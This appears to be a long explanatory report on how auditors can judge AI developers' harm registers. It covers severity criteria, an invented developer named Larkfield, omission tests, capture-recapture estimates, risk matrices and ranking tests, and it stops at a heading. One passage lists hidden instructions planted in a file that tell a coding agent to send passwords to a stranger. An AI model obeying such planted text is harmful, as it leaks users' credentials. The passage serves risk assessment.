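The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) provide a test that covers more kinds of harm. A company judges severity by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediable character (the limits on restoring those people to a position at least as good as before). Under the principles, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms, or with those that delay would make irremediable.

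An auditor can use this test to see whether a severity rating has left something out. A developer that rates harms only by the number of victims has ignored gravity, and one that rates them only by financial loss has trouble placing a false criminal accusation. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants uses a similar idea in its guidance on materiality, giving the example of a hazardous waste spill that affects few people but seriously damages the environment. In the European code, Samwald and colleagues likewise include a risk's reach and the difficulty of reversing it among the characteristics that developers should consider.

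The test sometimes produces a ranking too. If one harm is graver, affects more people and is harder to undo than another, it is more severe however the three criteria are weighted. A model that gives fatal medical advice to 200 people does more harm than one that gives the same advice to 20. But those 20 deaths are graver and harder to undo than 10,000 unfair job rejections, while the rejections affect 500 times as many people. The UN principles have no formula for settling that, so two auditors might both apply them carefully and still disagree.

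Incident classifications are another possible scale. The OECD's 2024 definitions distinguish AI incidents, serious incidents and disasters. A serious incident can involve a death, a serious violation of human rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A disaster disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources. These classes are broader than California's definition, and a developer using them could not dismiss a single death as minor. They don't rank a death against a rights violation, since both can fall in the same class. The highest class also depends on where the harm happens, because a city might cope with an event that would overwhelm a small town.

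Deadlines for reporting incidents don't provide a finer ranking of severity. Developers that follow the European code must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. The deadline for a breach is probably shorter than the one for a death because authorities can still contain a breach if they hear about it quickly, not because a breach is worse. Deadlines in American laws also differ for the same kind of harm. California and New York define a critical safety incident in nearly identical terms, but developers ordinarily have 15 days to report one in California and 72 hours in New York.

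### Who should write the criteria

The auditor can take criteria from the law, accept the developer's, or write new ones. Taking them from the law is the safest choice procedurally, because under ISSA 5000 the auditor may presume that criteria set by law, or by a recognised body that consults openly, are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. For a harm register, there are many signs that legal criteria are unsuitable. The American definitions determine whether a risk is catastrophic but don't rank harms. An auditor who relied on them alone could approve a register that ignored discrimination, and readers might then mistake legal compliance for good judgement.

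The developer knows its products best and can write criteria that fit them, but it also has an interest in passing the audit. If it defines severity only by deaths and financial losses, unfair job rejections will rank near the bottom of the register however many people they affect, and an auditor who applies that definition will find nothing wrong. ISSA 5000 allows companies to develop their own criteria, but it warns the auditor to look for bias and to expect more work in deciding whether those criteria are suitable.

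Criteria written by the auditor avoid that conflict but create other problems. Each audit firm might write its own, so a developer could fail with one firm and pass with another. A firm that hopes to be rehired has a reason to write criteria its client can meet. A developer might also learn what the criteria are only after it has failed to meet them. ISSA 5000's list of sources for criteria includes laws, recognised bodies, industry groups, scholarly publications, commercial products and the company itself, but has no category for criteria that an auditor writes for a single engagement. An auditor who also ranked the harms would be doing the developer's job and then assessing their own work.

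An auditor could reduce some of these problems by consulting the people who will rely on the report, then publishing the criteria before starting the audit. It would be better still for a standards body to write the criteria openly, because auditors could presume them suitable and the same criteria would apply to every developer. Until such a body writes criteria for ranking AI harms, an auditor will probably have to combine sources. The auditor can take a minimum list of harms from the law, use the developer's definitions where they pass a check for bias, and write any missing criteria, publishing them before the audit begins.

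The need for better criteria is somewhat urgent because, as The Paypers reports, an Illinois law will add independent safety compliance audits from the start of 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that neither California nor New York requires outside audits. An earlier California draft would have required them from 2030, giving the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. An auditor could do the work in Illinois by checking each developer against its own framework, and without better criteria many may do little else.

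### Judging reasons and coverage instead of severity values

An auditor can assess a developer's process and register without deciding whether election manipulation deserves a four or a five out of five, which none of these sources settles. The auditor can check whether the entries cover what the company's products do, and whether each rating identifies a scenario, the evidence for it and the main uncertainties. The auditor can also check whether the developer uses the same definition of severity for every harm, and whether it chose its ranking rule before seeing which harms ranked highest.

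Accountants already do something similar when they report on controls. If the auditor's conclusion covers the design of a process, ISSA 5000 suggests criteria about whether the company has identified the risks to its objectives, and whether its controls, working as described, would deal with those risks. The auditor does not need a list of correct answers to apply either criterion.

Such criteria can expose serious faults. Suppose a developer rates harmful dieting advice as unlikely because "users have not reported any cases", but the auditor finds thirty cases in the complaints folder. Or suppose the developer rates the same manipulation scenario four in one part of the register and two in another. Auditors who disagree about the severity of eating disorders or political propaganda could still agree that the ratings in both examples need more work.

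The main objection is that a developer could write excellent reasons for a self-serving ranking. It could also reduce the criteria to paperwork again by adding a paragraph of reasons to every rating. An auditor can guard against this second problem by asking whether a register full of the wrong harms could satisfy the criterion. "The developer records a reason for each rating" fails that check because the reason might be nonsense. "The reason accounts for the evidence in the developer's own files" is better because an auditor can compare the reason with the files.

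That doesn't fully answer the objection. A developer that cares little about slow damage to public trust could rank it last, account for all the evidence, and still meet the criteria. We shouldn't expect criteria to prevent this when reasonable people disagree about the values involved, but the developer should at least have to state its choice openly so that readers who disagree can discount the ranking.

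### Putting one criterion to the test

A first attempt at a criterion for the chatbot company might read:

For every use that makes up at least 5 percent of conversations, the register lists the most serious harm that could plausibly result, or records why the developer left it out.

The criterion is relevant because a third of the questions are about health, so a hospital would learn whether the company had considered bad medical advice. It is incomplete because a request for help with a biological weapon might turn up in only one conversation in a million. Adding the four risks named in the European code would cover that case. The criterion should also include any uses that the company advertises but few people have tried yet.

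Reliability is a bigger problem. Auditors can count conversations, but judging what is "most serious" requires the severity scale they lack, and they may disagree about what is plausible. It would be better to ask whether each use could contribute to death or serious injury, financial loss, or a violation of legal rights. The register would need an answer for each of these harms, so nobody would have to decide which was worst. The word "plausibly" could be replaced with a requirement to include any such harm that appears in the company's tests, complaints or incident reports, or in public incident databases.

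This makes the criterion more reliable but less complete. It no longer covers unrecorded harms, so the auditor would need a separate way to look for them.

The 5 percent cut-off also creates an opening for bias. The company could divide health questions into eight topics, such as heart problems and skin problems, and each would average about 4 percent of conversations. None might reach the threshold. To prevent that, the auditor should settle the list of uses before anyone counts. The revised criterion would read:

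> The auditor publishes a list of the product's uses before the audit. The register covers each use that makes up at least 5 percent of conversations or that the developer advertises, and each risk named in the EU code. For each one, it records whether the use or risk could contribute to death or serious injury, financial loss, or a violation of legal rights. It includes every such harm that appears in the developer's tests, complaints or incident reports, or in public incident databases, or else a reason for leaving the harm out that accounts for that evidence.

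This criterion is longer but still understandable, provided the auditor explains that it covers which harms are in the register, not how they are ranked. The auditor should also admit that the 5 percent figure is arbitrary. Two auditors could still disagree about whether a reason accounts for the evidence. Before relying on the criterion, an audit firm could give the same register and files to two teams working separately. If one team passed the developer and the other failed it, the firm would know which words to rewrite.

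## Working out which harms the developer should have found

Complaints, test results and incident reports contain only harms that somebody has already noticed. To look for others, the auditor writes an *expected-harm list* of what a competent process should have found in this particular business, then asks why any of those harms are missing from the developer's harm register. This *omission test* adapts the financial auditor's duty to follow up on risks that management missed.

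### One model, two products

The auditor studies the business first, because the harm a product can do depends partly on how a company sells it. In AUASB's example, two companies sell shoes, one from a shop and one online, and their business risks differ substantially.

A similar difference can exist within one company. Larkfield, an invented AI developer, has trained one model and sells it as two products. One is a companion chatbot with 20 million users, who talk to it as they would to a friend or partner. The other is a coding agent, used by 3,000 firms, that writes and changes software with little supervision. For each product, the auditor finds out who it might affect, what it can do, how it makes money, what earns staff a bonus and what has changed recently.

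| | Companion chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 20 million users, some of them under 18 | Engineers at 3,000 firms, and those firms' customers |
| What it can do | Talk, remember past conversations and message users first | Read private code, run commands and change live systems |
| Source of revenue | Monthly subscriptions | A fee for each completed task |
| What earns staff a bonus | More minutes of use per day | More tasks finished without human help |
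| Main change this year | Voice calls | It can now run commands, and used to only suggest code |
| Some harms to expect | Emotional dependence, bad responses to suicidal users, leaks of intimate conversations | Deleted data, new security holes, leaks of passwords |

The bonuses affect what staff want to find. AUASB's guidance covers incentives and pressures on managers, and lists staff pay schemes among the measures an auditor may look at. Larkfield's chatbot team earns more when a lonely user talks to the chatbot for five hours a day, so it has little reason to call that a harm. The coding team earns more when the agent stops asking people for help, so the auditor should look for mistakes that a person would have caught.

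Larkfield's engineers also use the coding agent themselves, including to maintain the filter that detects when a chatbot user may be suicidal. A mistake by the agent could disable that filter for 20 million people, and an auditor who studied the two products separately would probably miss this risk.

Some methods make this search more systematic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) starts from a structured description of the conditions in which a system operates. Assessors work through every category in this description, including those nobody considers risky, and think about how the categories interact. For example, the user's age and the time of day may each seem harmless, but together they might make an assessor think of a 13-year-old who talks to a chatbot until 3 a.m. on school nights. People with backgrounds in policy, safety, security, engineering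 and law usually split the work.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also points to methods from conventional safety engineering, such as the hazard and operability study. In such a study, a team asks what would happen if each step of a process came too early, too late, too often or not at all. If the coding agent deletes old files, for example, the team would ask what would happen if it deleted them before anyone had made a backup.

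The AUASB doesn't expect auditors to understand a business as deeply as its managers do. Larkfield's auditor still needs to know enough to see the connection between the coding agent and the suicide filter, which probably means talking to engineers and support staff before reading the register.

### Writing the list before reading the register

The auditor should write the expected-harm list before reading the developer's register, because a register that looks thorough makes it harder to think of other harms. An experiment in financial auditing provides some evidence for this. Senior auditors who saw a client's unaudited figures before deciding what to expect were worse at investigating an unusual change.

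Other experiments suggest that writing the list first isn't enough. The US audit regulator has said that auditors who develop their own estimates are probably less influenced by management. *When Does Developing an Independent Estimate Reduce the Biasing Influence of Management* tested this and found that auditors who made an estimate after hearing what management preferred were less swayed by that preference, but those who made one beforehand were still swayed. The explanation is that people give more weight to whatever they considered last.

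Larkfield's auditor can take account of both findings by writing the list, reading the register, and then reconsidering their own list wherever the two differ, before discussing any difference with managers. A written list may also be harder to bias than an estimate, because an auditor can move a figure slightly towards the client's without noticing but would have to cross out an item such as "emotional dependence" on purpose.

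The auditor should record what led to each entry, such as the bonus scheme or a complaint, and give a dated copy to a colleague outside the audit team. Larkfield shouldn't see the list until its register is final, because it could copy the missing harms from the list. The auditor can still publish the list of product uses that the criteria require, since that list doesn't name any harms.

In later years, the auditor should write a new list of harms from scratch. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* reports an experiment that confirmed earlier findings about the danger of starting from workpapers filled in with the previous year's work. Last year's list for Larkfield would describe a coding agent that could then only suggest code.

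### Where to look for harms

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from MIT, collects 1,725 AI risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts them into 24 subdomains. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24, so an auditor who relied on a single framework could easily start with large gaps in the list of harms to check.

Slattery and colleagues suggest using the subdomains as a checklist. The auditor has to ask about each subdomain once for each of Larkfield's products, which makes 48 questions. The answers can differ a lot between products. Under privacy, the chatbot might reveal a user's affair, while the coding agent might publish a bank's passwords. Under overreliance, a chatbot user might drop their friends, while an engineer might stop reading the agent's code before approving it.

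The repository doesn't rate severity or likelihood, so it can't help with ranking. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) adds that the repository doesn't show how to measure any of its risks. The repository's compilers also left out taxonomies that cover a single sector, so an auditor of a companion chatbot would need to look elsewhere for detailed work on mental health. Coverage of newer dangers is thin, with only 7 percent of the frameworks including risks from AI agents interacting with each other, a gap that could matter a great deal for a coding agent.

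Checklists can also make auditors worse at their job. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* cites two studies in which auditors with a checklist of warning signs were less effective at identifying fraud than auditors without one. One of them, *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools* (Asare and Wright, 2004), gave 69 auditors a fraud case from the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. People may stop thinking once they reach the end of a checklist, so it seems safer for the auditor to list harms from their study of the business first, then use a taxonomy to look for gaps.

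Incident databases record harms that have happened, but they also have gaps. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares three sources: the risks developers describe when they publish models on the Hugging Face website, the risks in the MIT repository, and the news reports in the AI Incident Database. The table gives the share of each source that falls under each of five types of harm.

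| Type of harm | Developers' descriptions | MIT repository | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

An auditor who learned about harms mainly from developers would hear little about fraud, such as criminals using the companion chatbot to write romance scams, while news reports would include little about emotional dependence. Rao and colleagues point out that slow, diffuse harms take longer to appear and get less news coverage, so a low share of incidents doesn't mean a harm is rare or mild.

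The developers' column should be read with some caution. It comes from a July 2024 snapshot of a site where anyone can publish a model. About 85 percent of the risk sections there contained no real information, mostly because developers had left the template blank. A large company with a safety team may do much better.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) likewise warns that incident databases favour highly visible events. It adds that aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses, while healthcare AI and content moderation have less standardised ones. Still, some researchers have turned incidents into taxonomies for particular kinds of product. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes one based on 135 chatbot incidents and another based on 499 generative AI incidents. The chatbot taxonomy is probably the better starting point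 for Larkfield's companion.

Complaints can reveal harms that never reach the news, and the *International AI Safety Report* recommends giving the public easy ways to report harm. But people complain only if they know what happened to them and whom to blame. If the coding agent leaves a security hole in a bank's software, the bank's customers may lose money without having heard of Larkfield. Someone who depends on the companion chatbot may not want to complain about it.

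Staff often know about near misses that nobody wrote down, though they may be reluctant to mention them. In research reported by the American Accounting Association, small changes to the wording of auditors' questions about fraud led clients to disclose more. Larkfield's auditor might learn more by asking an engineer "What nearly went wrong this year?" than by asking whether the register is complete.

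The auditor should also talk to people the products could harm. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their three sources leave out the views of users, affected communities and specialists in fields such as health. For Larkfield, the auditor could interview parents, crisis counsellors and people who have stopped using the chatbot. Interviewees can describe a harm in detail but usually can't say how common it is, and those who agree to take part may have had unusually bad experiences.

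Finally, the auditor can use open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do something harmful without a fixed list of dangers to look for. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for finding unforeseen risks. For example, a developer might assume that a model can help with biological weapons only if it learned about them in training, but testers might discover that a model able to read very long documents can learn what it needs from papers a user gives it. A few weeks of red teaming won't reveal harms that take years to develop, however, such as any caused by a long relationship with an artificial partner.

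### Going through the gaps

Larkfield's auditor uses these sources to put 24 harms on the expected-harm list. (The repository also has 24 subdomains, but this is a coincidence.) Larkfield's register has 30 harms, 18 of which are also on the auditor's list. The auditor therefore has six gaps to investigate.

Vague descriptions can make it hard to decide which harms match. If the register lists only "data breach", it isn't clear whether Larkfield has considered both leaked passwords and leaked conversations. Rao and colleagues found many even vaguer descriptions, such as "makes mistakes", and argue that a description should at least specify the situation where the harm might occur. The auditor could require this for a match, and should set that rule before comparing the lists.

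Next, the auditor checks whether Larkfield deliberately left out any of the six harms. Ziosi and colleagues say that a register should document its scope and assumptions, how staff identified the risks, and how the register has changed over time. The version history of Larkfield's register shows that staff considered and rejected two of the six in January.

In a memo, Larkfield considers environmental damage and job losses among programmers. It estimates the electricity that its products use and concludes that the amount is small, which the auditor can check against the bills. On job losses, it says that nobody can separate the effect of its agent from that of its competitors' products. That may be true, but a harm can be large even if it is hard to measure. The auditor should criticise this reasoning in the report, but Larkfield did notice the harm.

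Campos and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which a developer could exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the developer documents the justification. This would prevent many convenient exclusions. But scientists disagree about so many AI harms that a developer could exclude very few, and the register might become too long to be useful. The earlier criterion, that the reason for an exclusion must account for the developer's evidence, is more workable.

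The auditor should also check when Larkfield wrote the memos. A reason first recorded after the auditor asks about a gap isn't evidence that anyone considered the harm earlier. Many developers may have no such memos. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most of the 12 developers it reviewed didn't explain why they had prioritised some risks and excluded others.

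Nobody at Larkfield had considered the other four harms. In one, coding agents from two companies repeatedly undo each other's changes until a customer's website goes down. The auditor knows about this only from an unpublished incident at another client. Larkfield should add it to the register, but it would be unfair to treat the gap as a fault in its process. Another auditor might still fault the process, since the MIT repository includes risks from interacting agents.

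A competent process should have caught the remaining three:

- **Emotional dependence on the chatbot.** In the past year, 140 people who cancelled their subscriptions wrote that they or a relative had become dependent on it. Larkfield filed the messages under "cancellations", and only the marketing team read them.
- **Hidden instructions to the coding agent.** An attacker can plant text in a file that tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger. Larkfield reviews its register every January, when the agent could only suggest code. It gained the power to run commands in March.
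- **Damage to the suicide filter.** Larkfield organises its register by product, and its own use of the coding agent belongs to neither product.

The auditor can use these explanations to decide where to look next. The marketing team may have read about other harms in the cancellation messages. Larkfield launched voice calls in May, so nobody has reviewed those either. Its engineers may also use the agent for other sensitive jobs.

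Auditors can be too quick to accept or reject an explanation. Austin and Hammersley, in *Improving Auditors’ Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management’s Estimate Assumptions*, compared auditors who focused on documenting support for their preliminary conclusion with auditors who took a more balanced approach. The balanced group was less dismissive of evidence that contradicted management's estimate and made better judgements later. For each gap, Larkfield's auditor could therefore list the evidence that the process should have caught the harm and the evidence that it couldn't reasonably have. For hidden instructions, Larkfield can say that its last review was correct in January. But security researchers had warned about such attacks for years, and Larkfield knew when it was giving the agent new powers.

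The auditor should also examine the 12 harms that appear only in the register. Some may be trivial, but others will come from knowledge that only Larkfield's staff have. If ten of the 12 concern the coding agent, the auditor probably hasn't understood that product well enough and should study it further before criticising the register.

### Estimating how many harms both lists missed

Some harms may be missing from both lists. Capture-recapture, a method from biology, gives a rough estimate of how many. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back in the lake. If most of the fish they catch later already have marks, the lake probably doesn't contain many more fish than the biologists have caught.

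Software engineers have used the same idea since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between the faults they find gives an estimate of how many remain.

Larkfield's register contains 18 of the auditor's 24 harms, or three-quarters of them. If it also contains three-quarters of all the harms there are to find, then its 30 harms are three-quarters of the total, and the total is 40. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the number of harms they share:

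30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together, the two lists contain 36 different harms (30 + 24 − 18), so the estimate is that both missed about four.

The calculation works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a harm's presence on one doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. Suppose Larkfield and the auditor had worked from the same taxonomy, and their lists were as long as before but shared 22 harms. The estimated total would fall to 30 × 24 ÷ 22, or about 33. Together the lists would contain 32 different harms, so only one would appear to be missing. If there are really 40 harms to find, eight would be missing. The shared taxonomy would make the register's coverage appear better even though the two lists together contained fewer harms than before.

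The auditor can't detect this problem from the two lists alone. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which discusses using the method to count deaths at work, quotes a warning that neither independence nor an equal chance of being recorded can be tested directly. Harms almost certainly don't have an equal chance of being recorded. Nearly everyone who studies a companion chatbot will think of suicide, but few will think of the engineers who maintain the filter. Obvious harms tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

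More lists would help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources, because an extra source is needed to assess whether the others depend on each other. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several versions of the method on real software inspections. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows for some faults being harder to find than others.

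Larkfield's auditor could ask four people to write lists separately. But if each person studied different material, the lists might overlap too little, and the estimate could be too high. Someone who read only complaints and someone who read only code would list few of the same harms, even if together they had found nearly all of them.

The estimate also depends on how strictly the auditor matches entries. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists accurate matching as one of the method's conditions. Records of deaths are already hard to match, and harms have much vaguer boundaries. If a stricter auditor accepted only 15 of Larkfield's 18 matches, the estimated total would rise from 40 to 48, and the number missed by both lists would rise from about four to nine. A developer can also change the count by splitting one harm into five entries.

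A large estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a small one isn't good evidence that the register is complete. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show what the missing harms are. Four missing harms could all be minor, or one of them could be worse than everything in the register.

### Is the auditor's list only a second opinion?

Larkfield might object that the auditor has only compared one set of guesses with another. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2024) gives this objection some support. Sherman and Eisenberg work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and used public information to write risk profiles of five well-known AI systems. They say finding risk scenarios currently depends on expert judgement, "with significant latitude for subjectivity". As outsiders, they could include information that would damage a developer's reputation, but they recognise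 that developers are likely to know more about scenarios specific to their own systems.

In the omission test, the auditor uses the expected-harm list only to decide which questions to ask. The objection would be decisive if the auditor marked the developer against the list. Larkfield's auditor missed 12 of the 30 harms in the register, so a developer marked that way could lose points for correctly identifying harms the auditor had missed. The finding about emotional dependence rests on the bonus scheme, the 140 messages and the fact that nobody responsible for the register read them. A reader can check all of that without seeing the auditor's list.

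Omitting a harm shouldn't count against the developer if the only argument for including it is that the auditor thought of it. The auditor should be able to point to evidence that the developer had at the time, or could reasonably have found, and explain how a competent process would have used it.

Some subjectivity remains, because auditors search where they expect problems. A second auditor with a background in child protection might find three different gaps at Larkfield, but the two auditors might still agree about the causes. One might notice hidden instructions and the other that children can now make voice calls, and both could then discover that Larkfield reviews its register only in January. An audit firm that tests its criteria on two separate teams could also check whether auditors agree about causes, by comparing the process faults the teams find as well as the harms they list.

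## Testing the order in which harms are ranked

A harm register can contain every harm it should and still put them in a poor order. There is no correct order to compare it with, but the auditor can check whether the order follows from the developer's own ratings, whether the developer acts on it, and whether other people would give similar ratings.

### Four harms in three different orders

Larkfield, the invented developer, has now added the harms it missed. It rates each harm's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two ratings to get a score. The table shows four entries scored this way and in two other ways.

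| Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Ratings multiplied | Severity relabelled 1 to 10,000 | Both relabelled 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A coding mistake disables the suicide filter | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B. Users become emotionally dependent on the chatbot | 2 | 4 | 8 | 40 | 10,000 |
| C. Intimate conversations leak | 3 | 3 | 9 | 300 | 10,000 |
| D. The coding agent deletes a customer's data | 2 | 3 | 6 | 30 | 1,000 |

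Multiplying the ratings gives the order C, B, D, A, which puts A, the failure that could affect 20 million people, last. But Larkfield could just as well have labelled its five severity levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The order would then be A, C, B, D, even though every harm stayed at the same level. If Larkfield also relabelled the likelihood levels this way, A, B and C would tie.

This can happen because the ratings are *ordinal*, which means they put the levels in order but don't show how far apart they are. A runner who finishes fourth is slower than one who finishes second, but didn't necessarily take twice as long. Multiplying the ratings treats a severity of 4 as twice a severity of 2. Unless Larkfield has evidence for that ratio, any other set of increasing numbers would describe its judgements equally well.

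The gaps between severity levels can be enormous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI experts using a five-level scale, on which the lowest level covers financial losses of up to $10,000 and the highest starts at $100 billion. A loss at the highest level is therefore at least ten million times as large as one at the lowest, but someone who multiplied the ratings would count it as five times as bad.

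### What a risk matrix hides

Many companies set out their ratings in a *risk matrix*, a grid with severity on one side, likelihood on the other and a priority in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyzes these grids mathematically and finds that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. Very different risks can share a cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher priority than a larger one.

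Larkfield's leak and data deletion could be such a pair. Suppose severity 2 covers losses from $10,000 to $1 million, severity 3 covers losses from $1 million to $100 million, and likelihood 3 means a chance of 10 to 50 percent a year. The leak would cost $1.1 million and has an 11 percent chance a year, for an average loss of $121,000 a year. The deletion would cost $900,000 and has a 49 percent chance, for an average loss of $441,000. The leak scores 9 and the deletion scores 6, even though the deletion costs more than three times as much on average.

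In this example, the more severe harm is also the less likely one. Cox found that when this is true across a set of risks, a matrix can lead to decisions that are worse than random. That is a concern for AI registers, where the most severe harms are often the ones developers consider least likely. Cox also warned that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk because they have to interpret the categories themselves.

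A matrix can still help people in a workshop start talking and stay on the subject. The auditor can allow it but should ask for the estimates behind each cell. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU code accepts a matrix with ranges in percentages and euros instead of words. If the ranges are narrow enough, a reader could see that the deletion was the larger expected loss.

Risk management standards don't require a single value for each risk either. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses MIT's severity ratings of past AI incidents, which it treats as ordinal, with separate ratings for ten kinds of harm. A developer could do the same, though it would still have to decide which harm to work on first.

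### The dominance test

Some pairs of harms rank in the same order however the developer labels its levels. If one harm is rated at least as high as another on both severity and likelihood, and higher on at least one, it *dominates* the other and must rank above it.

B dominates D because it is equally severe and more likely, and C dominates D because it is equally likely and more severe. In each of the other four of the six pairs, one harm is more severe and the other is more likely, so the test doesn't determine their order. The auditor can therefore insist that D rank below B and C, but A could take any position in the ranking.

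Four harms can be ranked in 24 orders, and eight of those orders pass this test. A developer that ranked its harms at random would fail two times out of three, so passing is some evidence that a ranking isn't random. But an order can pass with the suicide filter (A) either first or last, as in A, C, B, D and C, B, D, A.

The test is also quick, because a spreadsheet can check the 435 pairs in a register of 30 harms within seconds. If the ratings were spread evenly and independently over a five-by-five grid, the test would settle the order of 64 percent of pairs. It would settle fewer if the severe harms were mostly unlikely.

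A developer that fails this test may still have a good explanation. In the dollar figures above, the deletion has the larger expected loss even though the leak dominates it on the ratings. This can happen when two harms share a rating, because one may be near the top of that level and the other near the bottom. Larkfield could then defend ranking the deletion higher, but it would have to show the auditor those figures and should use a finer scale.

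### Putting severity before likelihood

A rule from human-rights practice settles the remaining pairs. The UN's Guiding Principles put the most severe harms first, and on the usual reading, likelihood mainly helps to choose between harms of similar severity. Applied strictly to Larkfield, this rule would rank the harms A, C, B, D, with B above D because they are equally severe and B is more likely.

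Larkfield got the same order by relabelling the severity levels from 1 to 10,000, with each level ten times the one below. Likelihood could raise a score at most fivefold, so the more severe harm always ranked higher.

The rule is practical for an auditor because it requires only the order of the severity levels, not the distances between them. It also stops a developer from ranking a catastrophe lower by calling it unlikely.

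Ranking harms strictly by severity conflicts with ordinary risk management. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to weight each impact by its likelihood and match their efforts to the expected harm. A developer that always put severity first would work on a one-in-a-billion disaster before a serious injury that happened every week. Someone who imagined enough steps could link nearly any product to a catastrophe, so remote scenarios could fill the top of the register. Setting a minimum likelihood would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the minimum and estimate very small probabilities.

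The rule also makes the order depend heavily on the severity ratings. If Larkfield rated emotional dependence 3 instead of 2, that harm would rank above the leak. An auditor can't show that either approach is correct, so the criteria should specify which to use before anyone calculates a score. A developer that uses expected harm for most of its register but puts severity first for a few favoured entries should have to explain why.

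### Changing the weights

Larkfield could also take a weighted average of its two ratings. Nobody knows the right weights, so the auditor can do a *sensitivity analysis*, trying several sets of weights to see whether the order of the harms changes.

| Weight on severity | Weight on likelihood | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | B, C, D, A |
| 45% | 55% | B, C, A, D |
| 50% | 50% | A, B and C tie, then D |
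| 60% | 40% | A, C, B, D |

The leak ranked first when Larkfield multiplied its ratings, but here it never ranks first on its own, whatever the weights. Emotional dependence ranks first when likelihood counts for more than half, and the suicide filter ranks first when severity counts for more than half. Data deletion never ranks above third in the table. Larkfield can therefore rank data deletion low with some confidence, but it needs a reason beyond arithmetic for choosing which harm to rank first.

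The ratings can matter even more than the weights. If Larkfield raised the likelihood of the filter failure from 1 to 2 and went back to multiplying, that harm's score would double to 10, moving it from last place to first. A reader who saw only the final order would not know that it depended on one level of one rating.

In a full register, the auditor should concentrate on the harms near the top, because they get most of the testing time and safeguards. The auditor should fix the range of weights in advance, since a wide enough range can make almost any ranking look fragile. Weighted averages also treat the gaps between levels as equal, so the auditor should repeat the test with different numbers for the levels.

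### Evidence in the developer's own files

An auditor can find some faults by comparing entries that differ in only one respect. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, for example, a leak of identifiable data about more than 1,000 and up to 1 million people is at level 3, whatever the data reveal. If Larkfield borrowed that scale, a leak of 900,000 email addresses would get the same severity rating as a leak of 900,000 intimate conversations. An auditor can see that the second leak is worse without knowing how bad either one is. The two may be tied because the level covers a wide range of severity, but Larkfield should still rank the leak of conversations higher if both leaks are equally likely.

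The auditor can also compare versions of the register. Suppose a draft from 3 June gives the filter failure a likelihood of 2, which ranks it first, and the version from 17 June gives it a 1, which ranks it last. The auditor should ask why Larkfield lowered the rating. If engineers installed a second filter, the new rating may be right. If the file contains only a record of a meeting with the product team, the auditor has found an unexplained change in the ranking.

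A single change might be a mistake, so it helps to look for a pattern. If ten ratings changed without explanation and each was equally likely to go up or down, nine or more would go down only about 1 percent of the time. Such a result wouldn't prove that anyone meant to make the products look safer, but the auditor should examine those entries closely.

Spending shows whether the ranking affects what the developer does. Suppose Larkfield spends $2 million a year on preventing data deletion but only $50,000 on emotional dependence, which it ranks as the worse harm. There may be a good reason for this, since, as Saeri and colleagues point out, a moderate harm can be very easy to fix while a catastrophic one may be nearly impossible to reduce. Or Larkfield might be spending the money where paying customers complain most. The auditor should ask Larkfield for its reason and check it against the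 budget papers.

This comparison can mislead if the register doesn't show whether its ratings assume that safeguards are in place. The filter failure may have a likelihood of 1 only because Larkfield pays engineers to watch the filter day and night. If managers cut that budget because the harm ranks last, the failure will become more likely. A register should therefore give each rating with and without safeguards.

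Mitigation can also change the order of harms. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between AI developers or states at about 17 percent over five years if current practices continued, and at 7 percent with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigation. Environmental harm was not among the five most severe risks under current practices, but with mitigation its estimated 12 percent chance of catastrophe tied for the highest.

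### Asking a second panel

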